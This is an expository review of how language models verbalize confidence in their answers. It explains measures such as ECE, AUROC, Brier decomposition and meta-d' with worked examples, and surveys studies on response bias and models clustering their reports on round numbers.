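# Response bias and confidence-reporting patterns in language model outputs

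## What a confidence report is and what counts as response bias

A large language model writes wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so users want a way to tell which answers to trust. One way is to ask the model how certain it is of an answer. Its reply, given as a number, a label or a phrase, is a confidence report, which researchers call verbalized confidence.

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model answers "Canberra". The user then asks how likely that answer is to be correct, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the model replies "95". This number is a confidence report. If about 95% of the answers that get a 95 are correct, the reports have good calibration, and if wrong answers tend to get lower numbers than right ones, they have good discrimination. But the model might also have given a 95 after "Sydney". Some models give the same few high numbers after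 almost any answer, and in that case the 95 reflects a reporting habit and gives no information about whether "Canberra" is correct. Response bias is a tendency to report certain values regardless of the content being judged. It can't be detected from a single report, because a 95 looks the same with or without the bias.

### How researchers obtain a report

A number from 0 to 100 is a common format, but studies elicit it in different ways. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) prompts the model in a separate call after the answer, and describes 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty. Describing 70 as moderate may steer the model, since 70 is well above the midpoint of the scale. The template in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) does not describe the middle of the scale, and it shows the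 model its own full response as a "proposed answer". *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measures the probability the model assigns to each reply from "0%" to "100%", so the report is a distribution over 101 values instead of a single number.

Some confidence reports use ordered labels instead of numbers. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) gave five small Qwen2.5 models a choice of five labels, from CERTAIN down to NO_IDEA. Researchers then have to decide what probability each label stands for. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) assigned probabilities to phrases such as "almost certain" in two ways, using either a survey of 123 people or the model's measured accuracy when it used the phrase. Models also hedge in ordinary prose, with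 words such as "probably" or "might". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) trained a small separate model on human ratings to turn such sentences into scores.

A true/false judgement doesn't use a scale. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and a proposed answer with the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and recorded the probability the model gave to the first option, which they called P(True). A preference for round numbers can't affect this measure, but a preference for the word "True" or the letter A can.

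In the last format, the model decides whether to answer or pass. Ghosh and colleagues gave their models one point for a correct answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. A model that maximises its expected score should answer when its chance of being right exceeds two thirds and pass otherwise. So a model that states a confidence of 90 and then passes has contradicted itself, at least if it is trying to maximise its score. The models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

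### Token probabilities and repeated samples

Many researchers also measure confidence without asking the model to report it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 confidence methods for medical consultation. Four ask the model to state its confidence, ten use token probabilities, and thirteen measure agreement among repeated answers.

A model computes a probability for every possible next token before it emits one, and the probabilities along an answer combine into a score for the whole. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses their geometric mean, which keeps a long answer from looking uncertain just because of its length. However, these probabilities concern wording. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out that a claim with many paraphrases spreads its probability over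 all of them, so each version can look improbable even when the model strongly favours the claim. A false sentence can also look probable. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though every word fits the words before it. Many commercial services also hide token probabilities.

A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities tend to rise together across groups of questions, but they agree only loosely on individual answers. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, had four older models add "certain" or "uncertain" to their answers. The rank correlation between these words and the token probabilities was between 0.13 and 0.38 across individual questions. When the questions were sorted into ten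 groups and averaged within each, it rose to 0.75 or more in six of eight comparisons.

A researcher measures agreement by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counting how often the answers match. If eight of ten replies are "Canberra", the score is 0.8. This takes several times as much computation as asking once, and a model can also repeat a mistake consistently. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and found that for four of one model's nine errors, and two of the other's eight, three further samples all gave the same wrong answer.

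Comparisons between these measures and the reports conflict, so neither measure can be treated as the truth for grading the reports. In the small Qwen2.5 models, agreement among ten samples was about twice as good as the labels at sorting answers into groups of differing accuracy. Meyer and colleagues found stated numbers much better than agreement at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their result deserves less weight because it rests on fewer than ten errors per model and a coarse agreement score from three extra samples. Both measures have a more modest use in the study of response bias. Neither requires the model to pick a point on a confidence scale, so a preference for 95 can't affect them.

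### Early history, 2022 to 2023

The first studies of verbalized confidence used models now several generations old. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction problems, each labeled with the model's accuracy on that type of problem. Its confidence reports generalized unevenly to new kinds of questions. On questions with several correct answers, their mean squared error was 0.220, compared with 0.374 for token probabilities. On multiplication and division, their error was 0.155, no better than a constant guess, compared with 0.104 for token probabilities. The model also seemed to print a percentage only if that exact number had occurred in its training data, an early hint that a model may use far fewer values than the scale allows.

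Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic also tried asking a model to predict, as a percentage, whether it could answer a question. They saw no major gains in early experiments and moved to other methods. The model's true/false judgements did better. P(True) was reasonably well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, but typically lay close to 50% without them.

In 2023 two groups asked chat models to state their confidence, without any extra training. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT's stated confidence on trivia questions was better calibrated than its answer probabilities, which the researchers had to estimate from ten samples. The calibration errors were 0.068 and 0.140. Xiong and colleagues found that the five models they tested were overconfident, with stated values mostly between 80% and 100% and usually in multiples of five. GPT-4 did best, but it gave a random correct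 answer more confidence than a random wrong one only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better than the alternatives, while Xiong and colleagues asked whether it was any good. Stated confidence can be the best measure available and still be poor. For example, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, ChatGPT's stated confidence in the simplest format had a calibration error of 0.389.

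### Bias and sensitivity

Overconfidence sounds like a bias, and often it is one, but the term needs some care because two research traditions use it differently.

In survey research, response bias refers to habits of answering that have little to do with an item's content. Some respondents agree with most statements, some tick the ends of every scale, and others choose the middle. Language models also have similar habits outside confidence reports. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option of multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even their largest model chose it too rarely.

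Signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments on perception, defines response bias more exactly, as the placement of a threshold called the criterion. For example, a listener who has to say whether a faint tone was present in noise answers "yes" when the evidence for a tone exceeds the criterion. The listener's sensitivity is how far apart the evidence lies on trials with and without a tone. A reward for catching every tone lowers the criterion, so the listener says "yes" more often, including when there is no tone, but doesn't hear any better. A fainter tone reduces sensitivity, wherever the criterion is.

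In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) apply this distinction to people's judgements of their own performance. Sensitivity is how well confidence ratings separate correct responses from incorrect ones, and bias is the tendency to give high or low ratings when task performance stays the same. They describe someone who rates every trial as low confidence out of shyness. These ratings seem uninformative, but the person may still be quite able to tell good responses from bad.

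A model that prints 95 after every answer is ambiguous in the same way. It may have no internal signal of its errors, or it may have a good one but a threshold for "95" so low that nearly every answer clears it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, notes that the first model needs better training data or a better architecture, while the second only needs its reports recalibrated.

A theory of human perception doesn't fit a language model perfectly. A listener receives the tone from outside, whereas a model generates the answer that it then assesses, so Cacioli uses the theory as a measurement tool and makes no claim about how models work inside. There is some direct evidence that the separation between sensitivity and criterion roughly holds. In *Represented but misread* (2026), prompt changes that should have shifted only the criterion mainly did that. In the 14 comparisons where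 the models' answers had not already piled up at an extreme, the criterion moved reliably in all 14 and sensitivity in 3. The results were less clear across the full set of 72 comparisons, where sensitivity changed detectably in 28, though in no consistent direction.

The same experiments suggest that the criterion depends on both the model and its prompt, so saying that a model is biased towards high confidence is a claim about that model under certain instructions.

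### Why a high average is not enough

A model that reports 95% confidence on average may be right 95% of the time. In one experiment by Xiong and colleagues, GPT-4 reasoned step by step through grade-school mathematics problems, gave 100% confidence to every answer and got 93.6% of them right. Its average confidence was only 6.4 points too high. The reports were flawed mainly because GPT-4 gave its wrong answers the same confidence as its right ones.

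The Qwen2.5 models are a clearer case of inflated reports. They stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. On the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues could compare all their confidence measures, the models answered only about 28% correctly. Those questions are a small part of the whole, but accuracy anywhere near 28% cannot justify such high confidence. The two cases differ in accuracy, which the average report does not measure.

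How much confidence reports vary is also an unreliable sign of how well they separate correct responses from incorrect ones. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a hypothetical respondent who gives 100% confidence to every correct response and 99% to every incorrect one. These reports are almost uniform and extremely overconfident about errors, but they separate correct from incorrect responses perfectly.

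For this reason it helps to keep apart three patterns that people tend to lump together as "the model always says 95":

- **Near-uniform reports** use only a few of the available values. In some of the tasks that Servajean and Servajean set, Mistral-Medium-2508 used essentially two points of a five-point scale.
- **Extreme or central reports** crowd at one end of the scale or around its middle. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, while P(True) without worked examples sat near the midpoint.
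- **Reports insensitive to content** stay nearly the same when the answer changes, as when "Sydney" gets the same 95 as "Canberra".

The third pattern is the most harmful because such a report contains no information about the answer. It does not follow from the other two. A model that reports only 60 or 95 can still be informative if most of its 60s are on wrong answers. A model that reports random values across the whole scale shows neither of the first two patterns, but its reports are useless.

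## How response bias is told apart from self-knowledge

To find out whether a model's confidence reports carry information about its errors, researchers collect reports on many questions with known answers and summarise them with a measure. But several popular measures mix the model's tendency to report high or low confidence with its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Four imaginary models

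Suppose four models answer the same 100 questions and each gets 70 right. Only their confidence reports differ:

- A always reports 70.
- B always reports 95.
- C reports 90 on 50 questions, 45 of which it got right, and 50 on the other 50, 25 of which it got right.
- D divides the questions exactly as C does, but reports 99 where C reports 90, and 95 where C reports 50.

B and D both seem nearly certain of everything, but only D's confidence ratings can help a user decide which answers to check. Half of the answers D rates at 95 are wrong, so a user who knew D's habits would know to check those.

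To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), a researcher sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |aₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k, N is the total number of answers, aₖ is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and fₖ is the bin's average stated confidence, from 0 to 1. A's stated confidence is 70 and 70% of its answers are correct, so its ECE is 0. C's is also 0. B's is 0.25, the gap between 0.95 and 0.70. D has a gap of 0.09 on half the questions and 0.45 on the other half, so its ECE is 0.27.

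AUROC ignores the level of the reports and depends only on their order. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(the two have equal confidence)

With 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, there are 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. C gives the right answer more confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 of them and equal confidence in 850. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.738. D orders the answers the same way and gets the same score. A and B tie on every pair, so they score 0.5, which is chance. The rule for ties matters a lot for models that use few confidence values. If ties counted as zero, C would drop to 0.536 and look barely better than chance.

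The Brier score is the average of (f − y)², where f is the stated confidence in an answer and y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that this score splits into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − aₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − a)²
- uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

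The a without a subscript is the model's overall accuracy. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad. Resolution is high when answers with different stated confidence also differ in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so it is 0.21 for all four models.

| Model | Reports | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
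| A | always 70 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| B | always 95 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.2725 |
| C | 90 or 50 | 0 | 0.738 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| D | 99 or 95 | 0.27 | 0.738 | 0.1053 | 0.04 | 0.2753 |

A and C score equally well on ECE, although A's reports don't help anyone decide which answers to trust. The Brier score correctly ranks C first, but it ranks D last, behind B, because the penalty for D's inflated numbers outweighs the credit for giving its more accurate answers higher confidence. Yet D is easy to fix, since replacing every 99 with 90 and every 95 with 50 turns it into C. Replacing B's numbers in the same way can at best turn it into A.

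D's inflated confidence can still do harm. A user who trusts the numbers and checks only answers with a confidence below 90 would check none of D's. ECE is a reasonable measure of that danger, but AUROC and resolution are better for judging whether the model has any information about its own errors, which ECE measures poorly.

### The effect of the bins

In the table's resolution figures, each reported value is its own group. Many studies use ten equal bins instead, which puts 95 and 99 in the same bin and lowers D's resolution to 0. From that figure alone, D would appear to have as little self-knowledge as B.

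ECE also depends on how the replies are binned. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) computed it twice from the same GPT-5.2 replies to a multiple-choice knowledge test. ECE was 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of replies. For the open-weight model LLaMA-4-Maverick, the two figures were 0.115 and 0.078. Differences this large can reverse a ranking of models, and they arise because most of the replies give one of a few confidence values near the edges of bins. If a model uses only about 20 values, a researcher can avoid the problem by giving each value its own bin, though the accuracy figures for rare values will be noisy.

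### Calibration against resolution on real questions

Ghosh and colleagues compared three measures of confidence and found that the best one by ECE was not the best by resolution. The table covers the 842 test questions for which they had all three measures: the models' confidence labels, the agreement among ten samples, and the output of a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

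| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence label | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

The labels have a better ECE, but agreement has better resolution and a better Brier score. The models got about 28% of these questions right, so the uncertainty term of the Brier score is about 0.20. The resolution of the labels is about 16% of that term, and the resolution of agreement is about 31%.

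The labels' low ECE needs careful interpretation because the researchers gave each of the five labels a fixed probability and then calibrated the result, rather than using the raw number from 0 to 100. Calibration pulls a signal towards the accuracy observed at each level, so it can give almost any signal a low ECE, even one that carries no information. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the calibrated verbal confidence never exceeded 0.50 and stayed near the base rate, much as A's reports do.

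Resolution is less open to this objection, since relabelling a report can't add information to it. The result still covers only ten of the study's 30 combinations and a single model family. On a larger pool, where each measure covered a somewhat different set of questions, the ECEs of the three measures were statistically indistinguishable. The researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated and the labels the worst, and that prediction failed. The number of bins mattered here too, since using ten instead of fifteen lowered the probe's ECE from 0.050 to 0.034, almost level with the labels at 0.033.

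### Correcting for the difficulty of the task

According to *The future of metacognition research*, AUROC does not depend on where a person sets the thresholds between confidence levels, but it does change with performance on the task. When a task is easy for a respondent, the evidence behind most right answers is strong and the evidence behind the errors is weak, so the two are easy to tell apart. So a model may have a higher AUROC simply because it is better at the questions.

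Psychologists developed meta-d' to correct for this. It applies to tasks with two possible answers, such as the three that Servajean and Servajean gave to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a piece of text was positive or negative, whether a sentence came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. They also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5.

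The calculation starts with the judgements alone. In the first task, the hit rate (HR) is the share of positive texts that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate (FAR) is the share of negative texts that it labels positive. Then:

- d' = z(HR) − z(FAR)
- c = −½ × [z(HR) + z(FAR)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, in standard deviations. d' measures the model's sensitivity, and c measures its criterion, which is 0 when the model has no bias towards either answer.

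The next step compares the model's confidence ratings with those of an ideal observer. This observer receives a single quantity of evidence about each text, answers "positive" if the evidence exceeds the criterion, and is more confident the further the evidence lies from the criterion. For any value of d', the theory predicts how often the observer would give each rating to right and to wrong answers. Meta-d' is the value of d' whose predictions best fit the model's actual ratings, with the relative criterion c/d' held at its observed value. The M-ratio is meta-d' divided by d'.

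On the positive-or-negative task, GPT-5 had a d' of 3.24 and a meta-d' of 2.77, so its M-ratio was 0.86. Its confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as those of an ideal observer with a d' of 2.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings used all the evidence behind the answers. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) interprets a ratio above 1 to mean that confidence carries more information than expected, which can happen if the respondent gains evidence after answering.

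All nine of Servajean and Servajean's M-ratios were below 1, ranging from 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC tracked d', with a rank correlation of 0.9, and in one comparison it ranked two models in the opposite order from M-ratio. DeepSeek had an AUROC of 0.80 and an M-ratio of 0.69 on positive and negative texts, while Mistral had an AUROC of 0.67 and an M-ratio of 0.77 on speech and writing. DeepSeek's ratings separated its right and wrong answers better, but its evidence was also much stronger.

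AUROC matters more to someone building a product, while M-ratio is more informative about self-assessment. When Mistral looked for deleted words, its AUROC was 0.55, so its ratings were almost useless for deciding which answers to check. Its M-ratio was still 0.69. The model could barely do the task, but its ratings reflected a fair part of the little information it had.

Servajean and Servajean also tested whether instructions move the criterion c by telling the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. GPT-5 then avoided the risky answer in all three tasks, and on positive and negative texts its criterion ranged from −0.63 to 0.93 depending on which answer was risky. The other two models mostly shifted in the same direction but by less. Sensitivity also varied somewhat, as GPT-5's d' for deleted words differed by about 40% between some versions of the prompt. This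 experiment concerns bias in the answer, which is separate from bias in the confidence rating that follows it.

Meta-d' rests on the strong assumptions that the evidence lies on a single dimension, is normally distributed for each kind of item, and has the same variance for both. It also takes a lot of data. Servajean and Servajean used 10,000 to 20,000 items per estimate, far more than most studies of verbalized confidence use. In research on people, *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) reports that the M-ratio still depends weakly on task performance, and that its test-retest reliability is poor at the usual numbers of trials.

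### Open-ended questions

Most questions put to a language model don't have two possible answers, but some researchers apply meta-d' to them anyway by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two kinds of item. Cacioli (2026) did this in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* and later withdrew the analysis. Open-ended questions provide no separate two-way judgement for computing d', so d' and meta-d' both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Their ratio is therefore close to 1 regardless of the model's self-knowledge. The remaining differences between models closely followed the shape of their evidence distributions, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

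Servajean and Servajean are a little more permissive. They accept relabeling open-ended answers in this way, but warn that the assumptions may fail and that comparisons need caution when accuracy or bias varies. Cacioli makes a stronger argument by identifying a fault in the calculation that more data would not remove.

The revised paper uses a measure from information theory instead:

normalised metacognitive information = I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

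H(correctness) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the confidence, and I is how much the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio I/H(correctness) is 0 if the confidence is uninformative and 1 if it fully determines whether the answer is right. For the imaginary models, it is 0 for A and B and 0.17 for both C and D, so D's inflated confidence doesn't affect its score. The measure also ignores direction. A model that reported low confidence on its right answers and high confidence on its wrong ones could score high, so it helps to report AUROC as well.

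### Meta-d' when reports pile up at one value

Researchers often recommend meta-d' because it separates sensitivity from bias, and Dai and Wang use it for this reason in their experiments on confidence scales. They count a report as "high" if it exceeds 90% or 95% of the scale. They then simplify the standard fit to z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of right answers that got high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers that did. Because z is infinite when either share is 0 or 1, they add 0.5 to each count before computing the shares.

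B is a good test of this formula, since its reports carry no information and a measure free of bias should give it 0. With the threshold at 90, all of B's reports are high. The corrected shares are 70.5/71 and 30.5/31, and the score is 2.45 − 2.14 = 0.31. That number comes entirely from the correction and from the fact that B has more right answers than wrong ones. With 1,000 questions and the same accuracy it would still be about 0.25. The other models fare no better:

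| Model | Reports | Score, threshold 90 | Score, threshold 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | always 70 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| B | always 95 | 0.31 | −0.31 |
| C | 90 or 50 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| D | 99 or 95 | 0.31 | 1.29 |

C and D sort their answers identically, yet D gets the higher score at both thresholds. At a threshold of 90, D is indistinguishable from B. So when reports cluster, this version of meta-d' depends heavily on how high the reports are, which is the bias it is supposed to remove.

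The problem applies to Dai and Wang's data because their thresholds fall near the confidence values the models reported most often. GPT-5.2 gave a 95 in 42% of its replies, and the most common value for both LLaMA-4 models was 90. The scores on the standard scale, between 1.22 and 1.84, are too large to come from the correction alone, and AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 confirm that the reports carry information. Small differences between scales are less reliable because they can arise when a common value falls on the other side of a threshold. Cacioli's objection to the ratio also applies because the tasks included open-ended mathematics and four-option questions.

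The standard method of fitting meta-d' uses all the rating levels, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. But it can't measure B's self-knowledge either, because when every rating is the same, every value of meta-d' fits equally well, and any estimate comes from whatever the software adds to the empty cells.

Milder concentration of ratings distorts the measures less. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025), a broad comparison using human data, confirms that people with a bias towards high confidence also tend to get higher values of meta-d' and the M-ratio. The effect on the M-ratio was low to medium. The paper found no strong dependence on bias in the answers themselves, but that result came from a single dataset of ten people. It is therefore approximately true that meta-d' is free of bias when ratings spread over several levels,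 but false when nearly all of them fall on one. AUROC with half credit for ties works better in that extreme case, because it gives A and B exactly 0.5.

### Signal detection with token probabilities

Cacioli's two largest signal-detection studies use the average log-probability of the answer's tokens as the evidence, rather than verbalized confidence. They measure how well this log-probability separates a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Their findings on sensitivity and criterion therefore concern token probabilities, and may not apply to a stated confidence such as "95".

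In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested whether a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks tokens, works like a reward that shifts a human observer's criterion. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 168,000 answers at seven temperatures. Changing the temperature moved both the criterion and sensitivity, whereas a reward would have moved only the criterion. Between the lowest and highest temperatures, the area under the ROC curve rose by 0.07 to 0.15, while accuracy fell. The base version of Llama-3 dropped from 59.2% correct to 33.6% on trivia questions. The area rose because the probabilities of right and wrong answers had spread further apart, not because the models had learned anything. The analogy fails because temperature changes the answer the model is judging, whereas a reward in a hearing test doesn't change the tone.

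An exploratory comparison in the same study suggested that post-training mainly moves the criterion. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3 differed by 0.48 in criterion and by only 0.06 in one measure of sensitivity. But their areas under the curve differed noticeably, at 0.84 and 0.77, so the claim of equal sensitivity depends on which measure is used.

Token probabilities also reflect how natural a phrase is. When Cacioli had the models assign probabilities to the reference answers and to their own errors, the errors usually received higher probabilities. Randomly chosen wrong answers were much easier to separate from the right ones, with a sensitivity between 1.7 and 3.4. The models distinguish true answers from false ones to some extent, but this is hard to detect when the false answers are their own fluent mistakes.

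The study's automatic scorer rejected 30.1% of correct answers, which turned out to matter more than any of these assumptions. The July 2026 revision of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, which reuses the data from these three models and adds Gemma-2, shows that this did not affect all conditions evenly, although Cacioli had argued that it did. The scorer had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's because it failed on wordy replies. Correcting the scoring lowered Mistral's sensitivity from 1.48 to 1.12 and instruction-tuned Llama-3's from 1.39 to 1.35, which put Mistral below Llama-3. This undermines the first study's conclusion that Mistral was the better discriminator and only needed a different criterion. The revision also withdraws a finding that less accurate models have more informative confidence. Some correct answers are still marked wrong, so the order of models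 with similar scores remains doubtful.

A roughly twofold difference between models remains. Normalised metacognitive information on trivia questions ranged from 0.15 for Gemma-2, the most accurate of the four models, to 0.30 for base Llama-3, the least accurate. The models ranked in the same order by how much their accuracy rose when they answered only the half of the questions on which they were most confident. With only four models, though, two unrelated rankings would match by chance one time in 24. AUROC, a simpler measure, also ranked the models in this order, so it would have been enough on these data.

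### Checks on the distribution of reports

All the measures so far require a researcher to know which answers are correct. Some useful checks don't, because they look only at which numbers the model reports:

- the share of replies that use the most common value, or the three most common
- the number of distinct values
- the share of replies at the top of the scale, such as 95 or above, which *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adopts as its test for saturation
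- the entropy of the reports, −Σ p × log₂ p, where p is the share of replies at each value

Entropy is 0 bits if a model always reports the same number, and 6.66 bits if it uses all 101 values from 0 to 100 equally often. It is 0 bits for A and B, and 1 bit for C and D. The six main models in Dai and Wang's study had entropies between 0.95 and 1.88 bits.

These checks can show that confidence reports lack information about correctness, but not that they contain it. Reports can't carry more information about correctness than their own entropy, so reports with an entropy of 0 don't help a user tell which answers are wrong. But even the lowest entropy in Dai and Wang's study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.95 bits, was in principle enough to identify every wrong answer. The model answered 78% of the questions correctly, and marking each answer as right or wrong without error at that accuracy takes only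 0.76 bits. A model that picks 50 or 90 by coin toss has the same entropy as C, but its reports carry no information about correctness.

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) checks for response bias in part by comparing models' decisions about their answers with whether those answers were correct. The method borrows from clinical personality testing, where psychologists look for careless or distorted answers before they interpret a profile. After each answer, 20 models decided whether to keep or withdraw it, and whether to bet that it was correct. The screening flags a model if it keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. It also flags a model that withdraws at least half of the answers that nearly all models keep.

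Cacioli tested these rules on simulated respondents. The rules caught one that always keeps its answer but passed one that keeps 80% of its answers at random. To catch the second, a researcher has to correlate the decisions to keep answers with whether those answers are correct. Among the 16 real models that passed, this correlation averaged a weak 0.18 and was statistically significant in 14.

Four models failed. Three of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma 1B and a reasoning version of Qwen, had correlations close to 0. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was −0.80, so reversing its decisions would predict its errors very well. Cacioli's description of the failed group as carrying little or no information therefore doesn't fit R1. However, the published counts pair R1's two decisions for only 248 of the 524 questions, so it is hard to say whether the model really behaves this way.

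Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the screening because its decisions to keep or withdraw answers were unrelated to correctness, but in Dai and Wang's study its confidence reports from 0 to 100 had an AUROC of 0.79. The questions were different, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but they are a reason to limit conclusions from a failed screening to the kind of report it tested.

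## Clustering on a few round numbers

When a prompt asks for a confidence from 0 to 100, a language model typically uses fewer than 30 of the 101 values, and most of its answers are multiples of five. Researchers call this confidence discretization. Dai (2026) measured it in six models in *Rescaling Confidence*, which Dai and Wang have since revised as *Beyond 0–100*.

Each model answered 3,136 questions: 1,000 from MMLU, a four-option test of knowledge in 57 subjects; 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K; and 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. With each answer, the model rated its confidence as a whole number on a scale that the prompt described as running from no confidence at all to absolute certainty. The researchers set the temperature to 0, so the models always produced the most probable next token.

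| Model | Commonest report | Its share | Share of the three commonest | Values used | Multiples of five | Accuracy at the commonest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% | 79% |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% | 76% |
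| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% | 71% |

Only 21 of the 101 whole numbers from 0 to 100 are multiples of five, but they account for roughly 90% of the reported confidence values. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported absolute certainty on more than two thirds of the questions, and about one in five of those answers was wrong.

Other groups have found the same clustering with different models and tasks. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that Qwen3-32B used at most 12 distinct confidence values on each of four text classification datasets, and only eight on one of them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and letting the models reason first didn't remove it.

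Models also cluster on round numbers when they grade others' work. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, 2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate news summaries from 1 to 100 and collected 64,000 ratings. The models gave 90 and 95 far more often than nearby scores such as 92, and rarely went below 60. In *CBEval* (2024), a model graded 1,000 student essays from 1 to 100, mostly in multiples of five, and its most common grade was 65.

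### Coarser and finer scales

If models use only about 20 values, a scale with fewer values might lose nothing. Dai and Wang tested this with five scales and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows averages over all seven models.

| Scale | meta-d' | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 1.34 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 1.45 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 1.59 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 1.49 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 1.51 | 0.76 |

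The 0–20 scale had the highest M-ratio for every model. The M-ratio rose from 0.92 on the standard scale to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.62 to 0.68 for Qwen3-30B. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in the six main models, so the scale didn't noticeably affect the answers.

The result is a little puzzling, because the 21 steps of the 0–20 scale correspond exactly to the multiples of five on the 0–100 scale (19 out of 20 is 95 out of 100). A model that sticks to multiples of five could therefore make the same distinctions on either scale, so any gain has to come from the model spreading its reports differently over equivalent positions. The entropy of GPT-5.2's reports on MMLU rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, which shows that it did spread them more widely.

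### The M-ratio behind the 0–20 result

The d' in an M-ratio is supposed to come from the model's answers alone. Dai and Wang instead describe d' as the model's ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, which is close to what meta-d' measures. Their formulas for d' and meta-d' are both differences between two z-scores, and both use confidence and correctness. Their ratio can't correct for task difficulty because neither number measures task performance separately from confidence.

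Dividing the published meta-d' by the M-ratio recovers d', which is between about 1.8 and 2.1 for every model, dataset and scale. On TruthfulQA, GPT-5.2 answered 74% of the questions correctly and Qwen3-30B 58%, but their recovered d' values are 1.87 and 1.90. This d' therefore barely reflects skill, and the M-ratio is roughly meta-d' divided by two.

The M-ratios that Cacioli withdrew had a similar fault, but that fault kept them close to 1. Dai and Wang's go as low as 0.40, so their d' must depend on something else, though it is hard to tell what. A d' based on confidence reports should fall when the reports become less informative, but on one unusual scale Qwen3-30B's meta-d' dropped from 1.22 to 0.78 while the recovered d' stayed near 2.

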